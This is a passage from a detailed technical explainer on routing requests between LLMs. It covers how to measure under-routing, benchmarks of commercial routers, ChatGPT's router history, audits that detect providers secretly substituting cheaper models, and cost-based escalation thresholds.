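| Dataset | Oracle's advantage | Best router's gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 28.0 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 20.0 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 30.7 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

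The gains are tiny in absolute terms. On the science questions, 1.4 points is about four questions out of 300. After allowing for having tried several routers and kept the best, Shihab and colleagues couldn't rule out a gain of zero on any of the four datasets.

Some of the advantage in the table probably comes from lucky guessing. Three of the datasets are multiple-choice with four options, and if eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Guessing can't explain the result for GSM8K, which has no options and where the best router recovered the smallest share. The middle quantity also remains unknown, because when one kind of router can't find the information in the text, another kind still might.

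#### How much a simple table recovers

Lee's results look far more encouraging. His questions covered seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in both runs. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, solved 245 of the 294 questions, and at least one model solved 274, so routing could help on 29. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task recovered 21 of them. Splitting the table by language recovered two more.

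Shihab and colleagues compared their routers with the best model for each dataset, so their baseline already included the gain from a table that assigns a model to each task type. Lee's baseline was a single model for all requests. Together, the results suggest that much of the benefit of routing comes from knowing the type of task, and that routers add little when they have to distinguish between requests of the same type.

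Lee's figure of 21 out of 29 is optimistic, as he makes clear, because he chose the table's entries using the same questions he scored it on. With 14 models and only 42 questions per task type, some models will have scored best by luck. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the table may show which model suits each dataset rather than each task. The six questions that neither split recovered are too few to say much about, given how many results changed between runs.

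Like any routing by source, such a table also can't separate an unusually hard request from the rest of an easy category. It may be enough for an operator who mainly wants more correct answers for less money, but detecting under-routing still requires the within-source check.

### Step 6: Use shadow runs on live traffic

A shadow run collects the strong model's answers to requests that went to the weak one, which a live service's logs lack. For a random sample of these requests, the service also queries the strong model, hides its answer from the user, and has both answers graded. A request is under-routed if the weak model's answer fails and the strong model's succeeds. Running the weak model in the same way on escalated requests can reveal over-routing, and costs much less.

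The sample must be random. If the service runs the comparison only when the router's score is close to the threshold, it will miss the hard requests that the router classified as simple with high confidence. For agents, the hidden run must also use an isolated copy of the environment so that the agent doesn't send an email or change a file twice.

Checking a small sample of routing decisions against the strong model costs little. If a strong call costs 25 times as much as a weak one and the router escalates 20% of traffic, also sending 1% of the remaining requests to the strong model adds about 3% to the model bill. Grading the answers is likely to be the larger problem, because live requests rarely come with reference answers.

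#### How many runs a rare class needs

The number of runs depends mostly on how rare hard requests are. Wang and colleagues' data give a rough guide. Their hard band contained about 210 requests, which was enough to estimate the strong model's lead to within 7.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin of 5 points takes about 210 × (7.6/5)², or 485, hard requests. If the sample is drawn at random from all traffic, the total number of shadow runs is:

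| Margin of error | Hard requests needed | If 26.2% of traffic is hard | If 5% is hard | If 1% is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 points | 210 | 800 | 4,200 | 21,000 |
| 5 points | 485 | 1,850 | 9,700 | 48,500 |
| 2 points | 3,030 | 11,600 | 60,600 | 303,000 |

These figures assume that the two models disagree on roughly a third of hard requests, as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 did. A pair that disagreed twice as often would need about twice as many runs.

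Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that a router handles hard requests well. If none of 300 hard requests is under-routed, the operator can be about 95% confident that the under-routing rate for hard requests is below 1%. When only 1% of traffic is hard, collecting those 300 requests takes about 30,000 shadow runs. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten hard requests, and could easily show no errors even if the router under-routes a fifth of hard requests overall.

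An operator can shadow fewer requests in total by sampling more heavily where hard requests are likely. Suppose it shadows 10% of requests from a contract-review form and 0.5% of everything else. To estimate rates for the whole service, it counts each sampled request from the form as 10 requests and every other sampled request as 200. It still has to sample everything else, because that is the only way to find hard requests where nobody expected them.

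### Step 7: Test on kinds of request the router hasn't seen

A router that passes all these checks may still fail when its traffic changes. Developers usually split a collection of requests at random, train the router on one part and test it on the other, so both parts contain the same subjects in similar proportions. A stricter test holds out whole categories of requests from training, or the most recent month of a company's traffic.

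Wang and colleagues did this with their own difficulty predictor. They trained it on seven of their eight categories and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each category:

| | Overall gamma | Average gamma within sources |
|---|---|---|
| All categories in the training data | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Test category held out | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Most of the overall gamma disappeared, while the within-source average fell much less. The predictor had mostly learned each source's average difficulty, which doesn't help with a new source. With all categories in the training data, a router based on this predictor escalated more of the hard band than a random router did at budgets from $6 to $139 per thousand requests. With the category held out, it was clearly better only between $42 and $73 and between $121 and $139.

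The baseline, like the router, should be chosen without seeing the test results. Li and colleagues compare routers with the best single model, which they pick after seeing all the results. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that picking the baseline this way made no difference in LLMRouterBench's own set-up with its full roster, but mattered a great deal when they held out categories in a test of safety routers, which try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer.

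With 44 models to choose from, the router gave harmful answers 8.2% of the time. An operator would have used the model that did best on the training categories, and that baseline gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, 3.1 points more than the router. Picking the best model in hindsight for each group of test categories gave a baseline with no harmful answers, but nobody could have chosen it in advance. Under a random split, picking the baseline in hindsight improved it by at most 3 points.

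The win is less impressive than it looks, because in 82–91% of the rosters that Bhatti and Vaddina tested, the router sent every held-out request to the same model as the fair baseline. Accuracy or harm rates alone wouldn't reveal this, but the second step would, because a router that sends every request to one model produces no pairs to compare and its gamma can't be calculated.

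## What has been found in routers in commercial use?

In late August 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same 800 benchmark requests to six commercial routers in 14 settings. None of the settings gave more correct answers than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. The shortfalls ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

The routers choose models in different ways. OpenRouter sorts requests by type of task and picks among the models its customers used most for that type in the past week, so it follows popularity instead of predicted quality. The routers from Microsoft Azure and Not Diamond estimate which model will answer best. Nadir sorts requests into two or three tiers and assigns a Claude model to each. OrcaRouter tries many models and learns from the results. The vLLM Semantic Router assigns each request to a category and picks the model with the best record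 in that category.

For each request, the researchers recorded which model the router picked and then ran that model themselves, so that all the answers came from the same kind of set-up. The random router chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Gamma, described in the previous section, is 1 if harder requests always went to stronger models and 0 if there was no relation:

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 requests | Correct | Points compared with random | Gamma |
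|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 | 0.08 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 | −0.16 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 | −0.01 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 | 0.00 |
| OpenRouter beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 | −0.07 |
| OpenRouter beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 | −0.03 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 | 0.10 |
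| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 | 0.18 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 | 0.07 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 | −0.12 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 | 0.15 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 | 0.12 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 | 0.12 |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 | 0.05 |

Only vLLM's shortfall was within the margin of error, but vLLM had an advantage because Wang and colleagues set it up with the eight categories used in their test and gave it all their training data. It also isn't designed to save money.

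At $10 per thousand requests, the random router uses Gemini 3.7 Flash for nearly every request and answers 81.2% correctly. None of the 14 commercial settings scored higher, and 13 of them cost more. Paying more within one product didn't reliably improve accuracy either. OpenRouter's beta router cost two and a half times as much on its high setting as on medium and scored a point lower.

The comparison is a little unfair to routers that didn't yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released on August 13, less than two weeks before the test. For those routers, Wang and colleagues used an older pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. With that adjustment, five of the 14 settings, including vLLM and both versions of Nadir, did about as well as random choice, and the other nine still did worse.

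### Where the hard requests went

On most of these routers, a request's difficulty barely affected which model answered it. Azure's quality setting had the highest gamma, 0.18, meaning it sent the harder request to the stronger model in 59% of the relevant pairs. OpenRouter's high setting did so in 42% of pairs and Not Diamond's quality setting in 44%, so both sent the harder request to the weaker model more often than to the stronger one.

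These figures depend on the public index that Wang and colleagues used to rank the models, and some of the matches were approximate. When the team varied the uncertain scores, no router's gamma rose above 0.27, even under the most favourable ranking.

Azure's result also seems to come from recognising kinds of request. Within single sources, the gamma of its quality setting was −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nadir had the highest within-source figures, 0.21 and 0.17, but their margins of error were about as large as the estimates.

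Five settings tended to send requests with longer answers to cheaper models: OpenRouter's medium auto setting, its medium and high beta settings, and the quality settings of Azure and Not Diamond. This is the preference for short answers described earlier. Tuning the routers for correct answers per dollar could explain it, but nobody outside the companies knows how the developers tuned them.

OrcaRouter seems to have failed differently. It spread its choices over 96 models, including a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sent 30 requests to models that were no longer available. The source of a request did not predict which model OrcaRouter would pick. The researchers had given it 1,000 practice requests, but it had 187 models to choose from, or about five requests per model, so it may not have learned anything yet.

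Wang and colleagues didn't count under-routed requests, but their figures give a rough lower limit for Nadir's two-tier version. Opus 5, its strong model, would have answered about 82.8% of the 800 requests correctly alone, while the router answered 81.1% correctly. The router must therefore have sent Claude Haiku 4.5 at least 13 or so requests that Haiku got wrong and Opus would have got right. The real number is higher if Haiku also solved some that Opus would have missed.

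### Bad routing or bad models?

Wang and colleagues think when a router loses to random choice, the choice of models is the more likely cause. Their main evidence is their own two-model router, which was not measurably more accurate than random choice even though it responded to difficulty far more than any commercial product did. At $10 per thousand requests, its gamma was 0.40, or 0.81 when its training included the same categories of request.

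That router chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, which are so close in accuracy that even picking one at random for each request loses very little. A router can fall 5 or 10 points behind only if it uses other models that are worse for their price.

Most of the commercial routers had large rosters, but few of the models in them gave the best accuracy available at their cost. Wang and colleagues worked out the best possible roster for each budget and found that two models always came within one point of the best roster of any size. The models also specialised too little to justify a larger roster.

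The argument is convincing for Nadir, which offered only Claude models and used Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 for its cheaper tiers, neither of which was good value in this test. It is less convincing for a router that has good models available but picks others, because choosing a poor model for a request is also a routing mistake. A direct way to separate the effect of routing from that of the models would be to keep each router's mix of models but assign them to requests at random. If the score stayed the same, the routing was contributing nothing and the rest of the shortfall came from the models.

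### How far the results reach

All 800 requests came from English-language benchmarks, and each was a single message. Real users ask vaguer questions and follow up on the answers. The routers also worked without descriptions of the tools a model could use, even for tasks that needed tools, because their interfaces reject or ignore such descriptions.

The researchers picked Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 for the random router after seeing how well all 26 models did. A company choosing its models in advance wouldn't have those results. The researchers all work for Fastino Labs, an AI company, and included their own router in the comparison, though they acknowledge that it brought little benefit.

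Wang and colleagues' test doesn't include several of the best-known routers. They left out Cursor's because it picks a model at each step of a coding session. Copilot's isn't in the test either, although it now serves every Copilot plan, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). GitHub says this router considers both the complexity of a request and which models are available at the moment. If so, the same hard question could go to different models at different times of day, and a test on two days in August would show only part of that variation.

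### ChatGPT's router

The router that reached the most people was ChatGPT's. TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that before August 2025, users got the fast and cheap GPT-4o unless they chose another model, such as the reasoning model o3, which could take 10 to 15 minutes to answer. With GPT-5, ChatGPT started choosing for them. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the router chose a model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It also said it kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models themselves.

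The day after GPT-5's router went into use, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of its first day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He added that OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary" so that people would get the right model more often. He was in effect admitting that some requests had gone to the wrong model even when the router worked, though he didn't say whether those models were too weak or more powerful than needed.

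*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described the reaction, not all of which was about routing. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 (Willison, 2025), and many people wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. It also added a menu with three modes so that anyone who distrusted the router could bypass it (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

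#### The rollback

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI switched off automatic routing to its reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI gave maximising choice as its reason in the release note, which Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes.

Press reports gave other reasons for the rollback. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* likewise blames the habit of expecting fast software, and argues that OpenAI should have taught its users that a slow answer can be worth the wait. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users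 to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the expense of running reasoning models as the real motive. The loss of users and the expense could both have contributed to the decision.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but it became less prominent. By March 2026 it was an option in a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. In the middle of the year, Instant might still switch to Thinking for complex tasks, and users might see no sign of this if the reasoning was brief, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Company administrators could also choose the cheaper model for their employees by having the router's reasoning requests sent to Thinking mini, a smaller model that, OpenAI explained, used no credits.

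#### How ChatGPT chooses in late 2026

Most ChatGPT users now choose the model's reasoning level themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, with fewer levels on cheaper plans. GPT-6 Sol handles the first four, and only Pro uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra. For most paid requests, the choice is therefore how long one model works, whereas in 2025 the choice was between two models.

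Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, and can press Think to make it reason for longer on harder questions. (The help page says this is GPT-5.6 Luna, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say these users moved to GPT-6 Luna in October.) Sol isn't available to them at any setting. A hard question that Luna gets wrong is therefore not under-routed in the strict sense, because their plan has no stronger model.

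Some automatic decisions remain, depending on the plan:

- On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning when the user has selected Instant, and users can adjust this in the settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The extra reasoning counts towards their allowance.
- On the Enterprise and Edu plans, Instant no longer switches to a higher level, except in workspaces set up for medical routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still reroute requests for safety or personal finance features.
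- On any plan with a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another model once the user reaches the limit. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it moves from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at Medium.

Routing based on a usage limit can send hard requests to a weaker model, because it depends on how much the user has already asked and ignores the difficulty of the request. People who use up a Pro allowance probably make more hard requests than most users.

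#### Does the case show deliberate under-routing?

Nothing published about ChatGPT shows that OpenAI knowingly sent hard requests to a model that would fail them. The first-day problem was a malfunction, and OpenAI admitted it within a day. Afterwards, the router seems to have given free users more reasoning than before. The share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users*. If OpenAI had only wanted to save money on these users, it could have left GPT-4o as the default.

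The December change saved money, and it probably left more hard questions with a fast model, since few free users had picked a reasoning model when they had to choose for themselves. But OpenAI announced the change and gave every free user the same default, so a classifier was no longer labelling hard requests as simple.

None of this clears OpenAI either. Under a subscription, it saved money on every request that stayed on the cheaper model, and it never published the threshold. Seven per cent could have been far too low. Only OpenAI could have checked, by comparing both models' answers to the same requests.

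### Paying for one model and getting another

Customers using ChatGPT's router or Copilot's know that the service picks the model. In model substitution, by contrast, a customer orders a particular model by name and the provider secretly uses a cheaper one. The provider may do this without judging how difficult the request is.

Some sellers substitute a different model for the one the customer requested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) failed a model identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These were grey-market sellers, so the figure is weak evidence about established companies.

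Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the obvious ways to catch a dishonest provider and found that most are easy to defeat:

- Asking the model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name.
- Benchmark scores barely change if the provider uses a compressed copy of the model, which is cheaper to run. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its compressed copy 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.
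- Trained classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model's text from that of its compressed copy, although such classifiers identify unrelated models about 98% of the time.
- A statistical comparison between the provider's answers and the real model's worked on large models if the provider had replaced every answer with one from a compressed copy. When it replaced only 20% of them, the test raised the alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

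Better evidence requires the provider's help. Some providers return the probability that the model gave to each token, and these numbers change noticeably when the model changes. But they also vary slightly with the hardware and software, and a provider can stop supplying them. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution, because the chip can certify which model is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the text generated per second by only about 3%, but a provider that cheats has no reason to install it.

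#### Asking for random numbers

Newer audits extract more information from the text alone. Zhang, Zhang and Qin propose IRIS, which repeatedly prompts the endpoint for a short random string, such as a few digits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained in advance on these biases flags answers that would be unusual for the model the customer is paying for.

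Suppose the provider diverts 10% of requests to the cheap model, and half of the cheap model's answers look unusual. Each answer the auditor receives then has a 5% chance of being an unusual one from the cheap model, and 60 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one. But a single unusual answer doesn't prove that the provider is diverting requests. If the real model also produces an unusual answer 1% of the time, an honest provider would show at least one in 60 answers about 45% of the time. IRIS therefore checks whether there are more unusual answers than the real model would produce.

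The researchers tested IRIS on real answers from 17 models, which they mixed themselves, so they knew which model had produced each answer. With 80 answers and 30% of requests diverted to a cheap model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised a false alarm 1.7% of the time. When the cheap model was already known, IRIS could also estimate the diverted share to within about four percentage points.

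The 85% figure covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. The other 54 pairs were excluded because the two models were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related. This exclusion matters because a provider that wants to avoid detection would do well to pick a smaller model from the same family.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that all offered the same open model, and IRIS distinguished the companies in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in how the companies compress and run the model.

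#### Allowing for honest differences

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to avoid such false alarms. The auditor sends ordinary requests and runs a copy of the promised model to measure how surprising each returned token is to it. The score for a whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance),

so an answer that the promised model really wrote should usually score near zero. An honest provider may use unusual settings, which shift all the scores together. API-TAIL first corrects for that shift by adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, the auditor runs the promised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the most lenient limit.

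On 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. Detection depended heavily on the substitute. These are the rates for an endpoint that promises Qwen3.8-27B and replaces 10% of its answers, with 200 requests per audit:

| Model actually used | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
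| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 100% | 100% |

Using more requests usually raised the detection rate. The worst case was long answers from the developer's platform, where the rate stayed at or below 7% even with 400 requests and a quarter of them replaced.

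The audit would still flag some honest providers. One endpoint openly adds its own hidden instructions to every request, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. An audit costs less than $0.16 in charges and takes a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs a copy of the promised model, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude. IRIS can be used on those, since it needs only a trusted place to buy access to the real model. Mei and colleagues, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated all the substitution in their tests.

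None of these audits would detect under-routing by an openly automatic service, because such a service may legitimately use any model in its roster. They could also miss a provider that substitutes selectively. In the main tests of both IRIS and API-TAIL, the simulated provider replaced answers at random, but a real one could secretly route only simple-looking requests to the cheap model. IRIS uses requests for random digits, which look very simple, so it might detect far more substitution than a customer with difficult work experiences. If the provider diverted long, expensive requests instead, IRIS could miss the substitution entirely.

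## What reduces under-routing, and at what price?

Lowering the threshold always reduces under-routing, but it also adds needless calls to the strong model. If 20% of requests need that model and the router's score is uninformative, each prevented error comes with four needless calls. A remedy is useful if it adds fewer needless calls per prevented error than this, or if it makes the weak model fail less often. Detectors for manipulated inputs do neither on ordinary traffic.

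### Giving rare labels more weight

The routers that Garg and Sagtani trained almost always chose the smallest of four models, because 79.3% of the training examples were labelled for it. The standard correction is class weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for rarer labels. In the balanced version, an example labelled for the largest model counts about 19 times as much as one labelled for the smallest. The router then learns as if all four labels were equally common.

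With balanced weights, the logistic regression's agreement with the labels fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. The table shows how often it chose the labelled model:

| Labelled model | Share of labels | Chosen correctly, no weights | Chosen correctly, balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 79.3% | nearly 100% | 47.1% |
| Second | 10.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Third | 6.5% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Largest | 4.2% | 0% | 54.8% |

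The drop in agreement comes from easy requests. More than half of those labelled for the smallest model, or about 42% of all traffic, now went to a larger one. A larger model usually solves what the smallest can, so most of these users would still get a good answer, but the operator would pay more for it. Sending a request labelled for the second model to the largest also counts as an error in the agreement score.

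The share of requests answered correctly is a better measure of service. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both this share and the routers' agreement with oracle labels. One model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted 4,181 competition maths problems in four ways: directly, with self-correction, as a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and through group deliberation. The routers choose among these methods instead of among models, but the decision is similar because the other methods cost more than a direct attempt and succeed more often. On 423 test problems, balanced weights cut one router's agreement with the oracle labels from 56.3% to 48.0% but raised the share of problems solved from 61.2% to 66.4%, while using 3.4 times as many tokens.

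So weighting can improve the service while lowering label accuracy. But it doesn't give the router new information, and in Garg and Sagtani's test the weighted router was only slightly better than chance at telling the four groups apart.

### Labels when several models are right

A label can also mislead because several models solved the request and the label names only one of them. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, propose a method called CASLR that spreads the label over all the successful models:

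1. It groups training requests by similarity of meaning.
2. It counts how many requests in each group each model answers correctly.
3. For each request, it gives a share of zero to every model that failed. The others divide the label in proportion to e^u, where u is the model's count for the group.
4. A small BERT router learns to predict these shares.

With five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, CASLR averaged 79.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for a version whose labels named only the group's best successful model. If the label formula is applied as written, a model with five more correct answers than another gets e^5, or about 148, times as much weight in the label. That is almost a single-model label again, so the researchers presumably rescaled the counts.

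The improvement over simpler choices was much smaller. Assigning each benchmark to its best model gave 78.8%, and using the best single model for everything gave 77.2%. CASLR's lead over the per-benchmark assignment came almost entirely from two sets of maths problems. On AIME, the competition problems these models found hardest, CASLR scored two points lower than that assignment.

CASLR's labels leave out cost. If the expensive model is better in most groups, the labels favour it even for requests that the cheap model solves. This would reduce under-routing, but partly by over-routing. An operator with a budget would have to add a price to the formula.

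### A threshold based on the harm

A router that picks the more probable of two labels treats both errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that an under-routed request costs L, including the user's lost time and any harm from the wrong answer, and that an unnecessary strong call costs k. Let p be the probability that the weak model would fail and the strong one would succeed. Leaving the request on the weak model has an expected cost of pL, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p)k. Escalation is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)k, or

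p > k/(k + L).

If L = 20k, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A request with p = 10% has an expected cost of 2k on the weak model and 0.9k on the strong one, so it should go to the strong model. At p = 3%, the expected costs are 0.6k and 0.97k, so the request should stay on the weak one.

The formula also shows when routing is pointless. If 10% of traffic needs the strong model and the router can't tell requests apart, p is 10% for every request, and every request should go to the strong model. A router saves money here only if it can find requests with p below 4.8%.

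The score has to estimate p itself. RouteLLM's win probability doesn't, because it can be high even when both answers are acceptable. Class weighting also distorts the estimate. If 20% of requests need the strong model, balanced weights multiply the estimated odds by four, so a score of 4.8% corresponds to a true probability of about 1.2%. An operator who applies the 4.8% threshold to these scores without correcting them will escalate far more requests than intended.

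L and k also differ between requests. If a strong answer costs 5 cents extra, L = 20k sets the cost of an under-routed request at $1. If L stays at $1 but a long answer costs 50 cents extra, the threshold rises to 33%. The preference for short answers returns, then, unless the operator sets a higher L for tasks that need long ones.

Elbakoury and colleagues put a similar asymmetry into the training objective. Their loss is the cost of the chosen model plus γ times any shortfall below a required quality. In their example, the required quality is 0.950, which an expensive model reaches for $0.015, while a cheap model reaches 0.949 for $0.0006. With γ = 2, the cheap model's loss is $0.0026, well below the expensive model's $0.015, so the router still picks the cheap one. It would switch only if γ were above 14.4. The cheap model is arguably the right choice for a shortfall this small, but the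 example shows that a penalty can't guarantee the required quality.

### Rules that ignore the score

Where a failure is unacceptable, the operator can bypass the score with a fixed rule. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests and wrong on the other 1%, which are all one kind of question about drug interactions. If the strong model is always right, the cheap model meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality while failing everyone who asks that kind of question. A rule like the hospital's in the earlier example sends every such request to the strong model, however the user words it and even if the classifier would have misjudged it.

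Suppose 3% of traffic is medical, a call to the strong model costs 25 times as much as a call to the weak one, and the router already escalates 20% of every kind of request. A rule that sends all medical requests to the strong model then moves another 2.4% of traffic to it and adds about 10% to the model bill.

The rule can use a cheaper model than the largest one. Garg and Sagtani suggest sending medical and other knowledge-heavy requests to their 26-billion-parameter model by default. On MedQA, that model scored 78.4% by exact match, compared with 42.9% for the smallest model and 83.3% for the largest. Across a mixed sample of requests, its median response time was 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the smallest model and 10.6 for the largest. It achieved most of the largest model's gain over the smallest on MedQA, and its median response time on the mixed sample was about a quarter of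 the largest model's.

Their proposal uses a classifier to detect the subject, and that classifier will miss some requests. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that "Is this contract valid?" has only four words but may need legal expertise. The classifier is safest if it can only move requests to a stronger model, because a request it misses then goes wherever the ordinary score would have sent it. The operator should also test the stronger model on the protected subject, since a small specialised model can beat a large general one.

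### Checking the answer and trying again

Unlike a router, a cascade can use the weak model's answer when deciding whether to call another model. Elbakoury and colleagues show how much this can help in an ideal case where two models are each right half the time, independently of each other. If nothing in the requests shows which model will succeed, any router scores 50%. A cascade with a perfect checker scores 75%, because it sends every request the first model fails to the second, which gets half of them right.

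They also tested a real cascade on 1,319 GSM8K problems. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated the answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over if the rating was too low. The cascade got 97.95% right, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone. Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much as the cascade, or 2.70 times as much if the cost of the ratings is left out. Since almost all of these problems are easy for current models, the test is better evidence that the cascade saves money than that it helps with hard requests.

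The strong model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on escalated requests, because the checker passes it the harder ones. In this test, Sol got 94.1% of the escalated requests right. The gap between average accuracy and accuracy on escalated requests can be much larger. Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard, the weak model solves only the easy ones, and the strong model solves all the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The strong model's average is 60%, but a perfect checker sends it only hard requests, so it solves 20% of those it receives. The cascade therefore scores 60%, not the 80% that the strong model's average would suggest.

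#### Errors the checker accepts

Suppose the weak model gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong and the checker gives 80 of those wrong answers its highest rating. The operator can catch the other 120 by accepting only answers with the highest rating, but can't catch the 80 without escalating every answer.

In a separate test of small Qwen2.5 models, Elbakoury and colleagues found that 80.6% of the answers accepted by a checker requiring a confidence rating of at least 90 were wrong. A fixed program that compared answers with the source material accepted only 26.6% of first answers, but none of those was wrong. A cascade with this kind of source check scored 77.0%, compared with 67.2% for the largest model alone, and cost 1.12 times as much. Checking only the format is much weaker, because an invoice total can be a valid number and still be wrong.

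A model's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. Yang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b how likely its direct answers were to be correct. On maths, its average estimate was 81% for right answers and 26% for wrong ones. On biology questions with the relevant evidence in the prompt, the averages were 62% and 45%. A confidence threshold chosen on maths problems would probably work badly on those biology questions.

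Better checks can use up much of the savings. In a three-model example, Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that a cascade costs 9.8 times less than using the best model for every request if each check costs $0.00003, but only 1.9 times less with an LLM judge at $0.006 per check.

### How many needless escalations?

Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for a range of policies. They count a missed escalation when a policy picks a cheaper method than the cheapest one that worked, and a needless one when it picks a more expensive method. Any attempt at a problem that defeated all four methods also counts as needless:

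| Policy | Solved | Tokens per problem | Missed escalations | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt for everything | 56.3% | 18,200 | 36.2% | 7.6% |
| Most common label at each difficulty level | 65.0% | 28,900 | 27.4% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b as router | 73.8% | 71,300 | 18.0% | 33.3% |
| Self-correction if confidence is low | 78.0% | 45,000 | 13.7% | 42.1% |
| Self-correction for everything | 78.5% | 47,600 | 13.2% | 63.8% |
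| Gemma-3-27B as router | 82.5% | 279,800 | 6.4% | 71.4% |

Replacing the simple difficulty rule with gpt-oss-120b as the router cut missed escalations from 27.4% to 18.0% and raised needless ones from 12.5% to 33.3%. The change added about 2.2 needless escalations for each missed one it prevented, and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. If a missed escalation is 20 times as bad as a needless one, the change is easily worthwhile. But the number of tokens used by a needless escalation varies widely here, since self-correction averages 47,600 and group deliberation 622,100.

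Under the fourth policy, the model estimates its chance of success before it answers, and self-corrects if the estimate is below 70% or missing. This policy solved more problems than using gpt-oss-120b as a router, with fewer tokens. But self-correcting on every problem, without routing, did about as well, and the confidence test saved only about 5% of the tokens by comparison.

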